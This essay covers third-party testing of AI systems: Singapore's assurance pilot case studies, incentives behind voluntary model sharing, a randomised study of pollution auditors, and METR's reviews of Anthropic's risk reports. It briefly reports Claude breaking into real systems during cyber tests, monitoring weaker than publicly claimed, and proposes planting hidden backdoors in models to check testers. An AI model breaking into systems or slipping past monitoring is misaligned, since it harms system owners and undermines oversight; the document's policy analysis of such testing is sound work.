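Singapore's government has tried pairing organisations that use AI with private firms that test it, and publishing what they learn about testing. It needs neither legal powers nor its own testers to do this. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2025) announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and ran it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

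The pilot tested applications, which are products built around a general-purpose model. A company's chatbot may combine a model with instructions, filters and a search of the company's documents, and any of these can fail. Resaro, one of the testing firms, reported in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail a test for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) depending on the system around it. Good results for a model are therefore weak evidence that a hospital's tool built on it will summarise patient records correctly.

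### How the pairs worked

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 organisations with an application to test (the deployers) and 16 testing firms. About half of these 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The deployers included banks, an airport and at least three public bodies. Two applications had two testers each, and one testing firm only gave advice.

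Some companies and testers found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed it. The deployer decided which risks mattered, and most often chose inaccurate answers. Many pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

The main report lists no fees. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), which sets out the terms of the pilot's successor, implies that some testers had worked for free. They had a commercial reason to, because they could try their methods on a real product and meet possible customers.

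IMDA and the foundation wanted to know how each pair chose which risks to test, designed its tests and dealt with problems, but they did not ask to see the results. The published case studies therefore describe the methods in detail but give almost no scores. Some deployers also stayed anonymous, and some testers were reluctant to reveal their methods.

### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built a tool that summarises reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. The tool also recommends follow-up for the patient, based on American guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to use the tool on a large scale without a person checking every summary, so it needed a reliable automatic measure of accuracy.

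The hospital had already tried a standard score for the quality of summaries. Such a score may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless. The consulting company SoftServe kept this score for comparison and added a more detailed test:

1. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, and medical experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each.
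2. The hospital changed the tool's instructions so that it listed eight key facts in a fixed format instead of writing a paragraph.
3. A program compared each fact, and the final recommendation, with the experts' answers.
4. Another program applied the guidelines to the facts the tool had listed, to check whether its recommendation followed from them.

These separate checks let the testers distinguish a tool that misread a report from one that read it correctly but misapplied the guidelines. They also found cases where the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong. This can happen when two findings each justify the same recommendation, so missing one doesn't change the result. A test of the final recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes, although the same mistake could harm another patient.

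The scores are confidential. SoftServe found that its program for the guidelines didn't cover some unusual cases, and it never ran a planned check for contradictions in the experts' answers. Some of the tool's apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the test, as happened with some misses in NIST's face recognition tests.

The sample was also small for a tool that might work without a person checking it. If the tool had been right on 95 of 100 reports, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from 89% to 98%. With 950 correct out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 93% to 96%. But experts would have to label ten times as many reports, and the hospital already struggled to get enough of their time.

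SoftServe suggested that the tool quote the passage behind each fact, so a reviewer could check it quickly, and that it refer uncertain cases to a person. The case study doesn't report whether the hospital made these changes. It records only the new output format, which the hospital introduced for the test.

### An insurer's chatbot tested from outside

The testing firm Verify AI had much less information about the application it tested, a chatbot that gives road safety advice on an insurer's public website. The chatbot searches a document of about 200 pages for relevant passages, and a model uses them to write the answer. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the testers worked only from the final answers and did not know which model the insurer used, what filters it had added or which passages the search had found.

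The document was public, so the testers could divide it into short sections and have a model write questions about each one. They then checked whether the chatbot's answers agreed with the text and cited the right part of it. They also asked about road safety topics that the document might not cover, and trained other models to devise attacks. In total, they used about 160,000 questions and attacks.

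The chatbot often hallucinated, but the testers had trouble confirming individual cases and finding their causes. A false answer could mean that the search had found the wrong passage or that the model had ignored the right one. The insurer would fix the first problem by improving the search and the second by changing the model or its instructions.

Many of the answers first counted as errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions. A refusal is unhelpful but much less dangerous than false advice about driving, so a single accuracy score would have misled the insurer.

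The test took about 8 hours of the insurer's time and 38 hours of the testers', and cost less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models. Testing from outside can therefore be cheap and cover many questions. The hospital's test covered far fewer cases but could show more about why the tool failed. Because checking the steps inside an application takes more work, the foundation recommends it mainly when mistakes would be serious.

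Four pairs could not run such checks because the application kept no record of its steps. After testing an assistant for money-laundering investigators, Resaro advised companies to plan for detailed logs when they first design a system (AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025)).

### Making realistic test cases

Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data. Ready-made test sets rarely covered a company's own documents and rules, past records often lacked correct answers, and live customer data was unavailable during the pilot. The table shows how five pairs obtained their test cases. Details of the last two come from AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) and *AskMax* (2025).

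| Application | Source of test cases | Number | Main method of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | Past reports labelled by experts | About 100 | Fixed rules |
| Insurer's chatbot | Questions and attacks, mostly written by models | About 160,000 | Models, with human checks |
| Money-laundering assistant | Invented alerts and queries | 700 | Fixed rules, after a model extracted the facts |
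| Malaysian customer service chatbot | The deployer's questions, plus attacks based on them | 748 | Automated score, with some expert review |
| Changi Airport chatbot | Simulated conversations and attacks | About 100 conversations per topic and 27,000 attacks | Automated judges, with some human checks |

Resaro had no client data for the money-laundering assistant, so it invented alerts. One advantage was that Resaro already knew the correct facts. It also corrupted some records, for example by adding spelling mistakes or negative ages, to test how the assistant handled bad data.

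The makers of the Malaysian chatbot worried that a model developed abroad might not account for local racial and religious sensitivities. They wrote 68 questions on these and other safety subjects, and the testing firm AIDX used ten attack methods to turn them into 680 more. But all 748 cases came from the same 68 questions, so the tests would probably miss any subject the company had not thought of.

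Model-written questions can also be unlike anything a real user would ask, as AIDX found when testing a health chatbot. For the airport chatbot, Guardrails AI tried to avoid this by simulating whole conversations with different kinds of traveller, including ordinary-looking requests that might confuse the system.

Test questions are easy to generate, but finding rare failures takes a great many of them. If a failure occurs 0.01% of the time and the prompts are independent, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. In the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough for that level of confidence, but that many would give only a 63% chance.

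### When one model grades another

The airport and insurer tests produced too many answers for people to read, so the testers had models grade them. Most other pairs also used models as graders, 13 or 14 of the 17 (the main report's table and text give different counts).

A model used as a judge can make systematic mistakes, and its reasons for a grade may be hard to check. It may also share blind spots with the model it is grading, especially if both come from the same family. PwC, which tested applications for two banks, warns of this bias but says it has not seen it in its own assessments.

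When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it finds, as could happen with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It will reject 67 answers, more than three times the number that are wrong, and 49 of those rejections will be false alarms. Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor check on a judge, because one that approved all 1,000 answers would match accurate reviewers 98% of the time while finding no failures.

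For the airport chatbot, Guardrails AI adjusted its judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport. One judge split each answer into claims and checked whether the airport's own information supported each one. People then reviewed a sample of the results from every topic. Verify AI compared its judges with human graders and relied on those that gave the most consistent answers, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

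For the Malaysian chatbot, experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low scores. This would catch acceptable answers that the automated scoring had marked unsafe, but not unsafe answers it had passed. The hospital's test mostly avoided the problem by using fixed rules, which work for counting polyps but not for judging whether an answer is offensive.

Averages can hide serious failures even if every grade is correct. AIDX rated the health chatbot's replies from 1, for fully complying with an inappropriate request, to 5, for refusing and changing the subject. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. For example, 1,000 replies would average 4.9 if 975 scored 5 and 25 scored 1.

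### What the pilot can establish

The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test real applications in a few weeks at modest cost, and it identifies the obstacles they are likely to meet. It can't show how often such applications fail. The deployers volunteered, and organisations with careless practices were probably less likely to. The deployers also chose which risks to test, and sometimes left out others they considered important. The makers of the Malaysian chatbot listed accuracy as a priority, but they and their tester tested only safety.

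There is also little public evidence that testing improved the applications. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport manager said that the testers' report highlighted areas needing improvement. The head of the company behind the money-laundering assistant credited Resaro with making the product more resilient. Both statements appear in the testers' own publicity, without before-and-after scores.

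Confidentiality probably helped attract volunteers, but IMDA could have collected the results privately and published totals, such as how many of the 17 tests found a serious fault and how many deployers fixed it. IMDA did not ask for the results, so it cannot tell the public whether the applications were safe.

### From the pilot to standards and accreditation

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation made the pilot a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Despite its name, it provides no software environment for tests, and unlike the EU's sandboxes it offers no protection from fines. Results are confidential by default, and deployers can exclude regulators. Deployers and testers agree their own commercial terms, so a deployer may be paying its own tester. IMDA was working towards covering part of the fees, with preference for tests in Singapore.

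AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) adds 13 cases, including a chatbot for children and AI agents for accounting, to the original 17. Three deployers from the pilot, including Changi General Hospital, returned with different testers. This suggests they found the exercise useful, though not necessarily that it made their products safer.

Participants in the pilot had asked for common standards, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. IMDA has since published voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and how to decide whether a score is good enough. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The proposed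 standard builds partly on the starter kit and the sandbox, according to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026).

Participants had also wanted accreditation for testers. The government announced a programme for this in May 2026. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as reportedly the first in Asia. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* lists criteria that include technical competence, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation can help customers choose a competent tester, but it does not certify the applications the tester examines.

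On 14 October IMDA presented the accreditation programme, a guide to testing AI agents and a taskforce on cyber threats (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). Only three of the pilot's 17 applications had used a model to direct an agent's work. An agent can give a correct final answer after opening a file it should not have opened, so the new guide covers the tools the agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made, as well as its final answer (Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises testers to reproduce an agent's tools and memory faithfully but isolate the test from live systems. The UK institute's July incident showed that this isolation is necessary.

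The UK government has also tried to encourage private testing. Its 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aims to remove barriers to the growth of the assurance market, including testers' limited access to information about the systems they assess. It proposes that a consortium of interested organisations work out what information testers need. This could lead to guidelines but would not give testers a legal right of access. The Singapore cases suggest what such guidelines might include. Verify AI wanted minimum standards of transparency for audits like the insurer's, and the hospital's test depended on seeing the facts behind each recommendation. A company that buys a test could also write these requirements into the contract without waiting for national guidelines.

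## Why each side takes part, and what biases the results

Singapore's pilot depended on volunteers, and so do most tests of frontier models. A developer that volunteers usually expects to do well, and a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason not to disappoint the developer. Both can make published results too favorable.

### What developers gain and risk

Developers gain expertise they can't hire, such as the NNSA's knowledge of nuclear weapons. They also get early warning of faults, and even preparing for an outside review can reveal one. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as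 serious.

Developers also gain credibility. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything. An outsider who has seen the evidence can vouch for it. This is especially useful to a company that needs investors' trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) notes that by late October Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document US companies submit before selling shares to the public.

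Cooperation can also bring developers goodwill from officials who buy AI, and a say in the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all commented on the draft of the secret US review framework. Developers also seek influence in other ways. A leaked AI bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill.

Developers that take part risk delays, leaks, unwelcome findings and having those findings used against them. A White House request delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. Anthropic had to withdraw two models because officials took a reported weakness much more seriously than the company did.

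### What governments gain and risk

Governments mainly want to learn about upcoming models early. According to IFP, companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret from competitors, and policymakers tend to receive "high-level and sanitized" briefings. The cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. Testers who examine a model early can warn other agencies and ask the developer for changes.

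Governments, in turn, come to depend on the companies. A testing body without legal powers needs the developer's permission to test the next model, so it has a reason to report problems privately and soften public criticism. The UK institute has not obviously done this. In August 2026 it published a damaging account of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic then released its next Mythos model without giving the institute early access. No public evidence connects the two events, but an institute that relies on permission has to consider, each time it publishes, that criticism might lead to a loss of access.

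Company donations could add to the dependence, because a company could stop giving after a bad review. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropies could help pay for the US centre's fellowships and partnerships. Congress would still fund the core work.

### A simple model of the decision to share

Suppose a review lasts *t* days and each day of delay costs the developer *c*. The tester has a probability *p* of finding something serious, which would cost the developer *L* in lost sales, repairs and penalties. If the gains from taking part are worth *G*, the developer should share its model when

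*G* > *ct* + *pL*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer values the gains from sharing at $40 million. Sharing would mean a 30-day review, with each day of delay costing $1 million and a 10% chance of a finding that would cost $200 million. The expected cost is $50 million, made up of $30 million from delay and $20 million from a possible bad finding, so the developer declines. The table shows how different changes would affect its choice.

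| Change | Cost of delay | Expected cost of a bad finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $20 million | Declines |
| The review takes 15 days | $15 million | $20 million | Shares |
| Liability protection reduces the cost of a finding to $80 million | $30 million | $8 million | Shares |
| A law sets a $600 million fine, with a 2% chance of having to pay it after refusing | $30 million | $20 million | Shares, because refusing now costs an expected $12 million and sharing a net $10 million |
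| The tester misses three-quarters of serious problems | $30 million | $5 million | Shares |

The last row shows how voluntary access can bias results. A developer may refuse a thorough tester but accept a lenient one, and a tester who knows this has a reason to be lenient.

Developers that volunteer may also be safer than average. Under the original terms, this developer would share if it thought the chance of a serious finding was below 5%. Developers that thought their chance was higher would stay away, so readers could learn little about them from a published set of good results. Outsiders could treat a refusal as a bad sign, but only if they know who refused and why.

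The model leaves out one reason for developers to welcome bad results, which is that they can fix a fault before it causes harm. This benefit is largest when the tester reports privately, because the developer then avoids bad publicity. Confidentiality therefore encourages developers to take part but makes it harder for the public to judge the results.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, predicts that voluntary sharing will become inadequate as transparency becomes more costly for companies. In the example, if a day's delay cost $2 million instead of $1 million, the developer would refuse even the 15-day review. The CNAS report recommends that the White House plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails.

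### A randomised study of pollution auditors

The best field evidence on biased testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement.

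Plants outside the new scheme paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. For the lower fee, some auditors probably never took all the measurements they reported.

The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
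- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

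| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means 75% to 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old rules apparently preferred to report figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would raise suspicion.

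Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the incentives, rather than entirely from the scheme attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Part of the average effect also comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings makes the fall in pollution about half as large.

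The experiment can't show which change mattered most because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

### How far the study applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. But AI developers also commonly choose their testers. Under the September accord they are to hire their own auditors, and under the EU's Code of Practice they will often pay the evaluators they choose. The study gives good reason to expect some bias when developers choose their testers, but not false reports at the rate found in Gujarat. AI evaluators who want to please a developer can choose an easier test or describe a finding more gently, which is subtler than inventing a result.

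Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. If AI developers can refuse testing, fewer may take part when they are assigned stricter testers. The Gujarat rules would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to take part.

AI is also harder to measure than chimney emissions. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Teams can also repeat a hacking test on the same model and compare scores, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk that a model will escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

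Planting a fault is one way to check the testers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the inspector reports the change. A government could similarly train a model with a hidden backdoor and give it to several testing firms. Firms that repeatedly missed such faults would lose work. This would measure a firm's skill more than its honesty about a valued client, unless the firm believed it was testing a real client's model. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

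Random assignment would be less useful for frontier models, because few organisations can test them well. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, but if only three testers were qualified to assess a frontier model, all of them might have close ties to the developer.

Ties between evaluators and developers need not involve money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Paying METR from a central pool would not remove these ties.

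### What METR learned from withheld evidence

Even an unbiased tester can give the public a misleading picture if the developer decides which evidence to release. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and gave METR a fuller version.

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not reverse their overall conclusion, but monitoring is one of the protections that would matter if models became more capable.

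The same report shows how wording can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public version described AI as having sped up Anthropic's work considerably, but less than twofold. The fuller version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This resembles the Gujarat readings just below the limit, but a single estimate can't establish a pattern, and Anthropic itself gave METR the evidence to challenge its wording.

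Summaries are a poor substitute for evidence when experts could disagree about what it means. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Other experts who might interpret that evidence differently can't see it.

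METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in its updated review. This is evidence that METR does not only flatter the company. But under the older terms, Anthropic could block a review completely, so published reviews alone can't show how often a developer suppresses criticism.

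The terms improved in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require redactions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

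Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection is sound, because a bank can't send its supervisor away. But METR's reviews have given the public information it would not otherwise have had, even if METR can't make Anthropic act on them.

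### Licensed verifiers and federal research centres

One proposal, which the draft Great American AI Act adopts, is for a government to license private verification organisations that developers would then have to hire. Private firms could grow faster than a government office and pay specialists more. IFP used a salary of about $195,000 as the midpoint for the US centre's technical staff and expected senior researchers to cost more. A verifier could also lose its licence if it did poor work.

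Gujarat is the best argument against relying on licences. Its auditors often filed false reports, even though they had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. A licence is much more likely to work if someone regularly checks the verifier's results and the developer doesn't control the verifier's pay. Licensing rules would also have to exclude verifiers backed by a developer's rivals. Such backing was critics' main objection to the proposed medical laboratories.

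Federally funded research centres would not need developers' money, but many depend on the Defense Department, which itself uses frontier AI. These centres would be better suited to checking a classified technical result than to questioning whether the government should have restricted a model.

Any assessor that holds a model's weights becomes a target for spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with a computing facility designed to resist attacks by foreign states. It estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It suggests that technology companies could share some of the costs, but the centre would then depend on those companies, which a public assessor is supposed to avoid.

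### Central funding

A government could charge every frontier developer a fee, pool the money and choose the testers itself. This option has the strongest evidence behind it because a similar arrangement worked in Gujarat. Testers would no longer lose income by reporting a serious fault, and a fixed payment could cover the full cost of careful work.

The objection is that testers would then have to please whoever runs the pool. Officials could choose testers to protect a favoured company or punish another. Assigning qualified testers at random would limit this, as would a fund whose managers the government can't easily dismiss. Developers would still control access unless the law required them to provide it.

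### Protection for outside researchers and employees

Researchers who test a public model's safeguards without permission can look like attackers, and may lose their accounts or face legal threats. A law could protect those who test in good faith. They don't need an invitation from the developer, so they have little reason to be lenient. Many people working independently can also find weaknesses that a small official team missed.

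But criminals could claim the same protection, and an honest researcher could publish a method that others misuse. A law could reduce both risks by requiring researchers to avoid harming others, report serious weaknesses privately and give the developer time to fix them.

Outside researchers can't examine a company's unreleased models or internal records, but its employees can. Egan and colleagues therefore want Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers. An employee could reveal that a company had withheld a bad result from its testers. But an employee who has seen only part of the evidence might raise a false alarm or expose secrets unnecessarily. Letting employees report confidentially to a government office with technical staff would make both less likely, though they would have to trust that office to act.

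### Minimum rules for publishing results

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators do good work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. She adds that developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult. But she accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but not the prompts.

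Compulsory publication might also deter developers from taking part. In the earlier example, the developer shared when a bad finding would cost it $80 million but not when it would cost $200 million. If a publication rule raised the cost from $80 million to $200 million, the developer would not share, and there would be no review to publish. A legal duty to take part would avoid this problem, but voluntary programmes need a publication rule that developers can accept.

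Such a rule could first require testers to disclose facts that reveal no trade secrets or methods of attack: who chose and paid them, what access they had, how many times they ran each test and whether the developer could block or edit the report. They would also state whether redacted material affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* already does this, stating that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Government testers could add the same statement to their reports, and publish the details of a weakness once the developer has fixed it.
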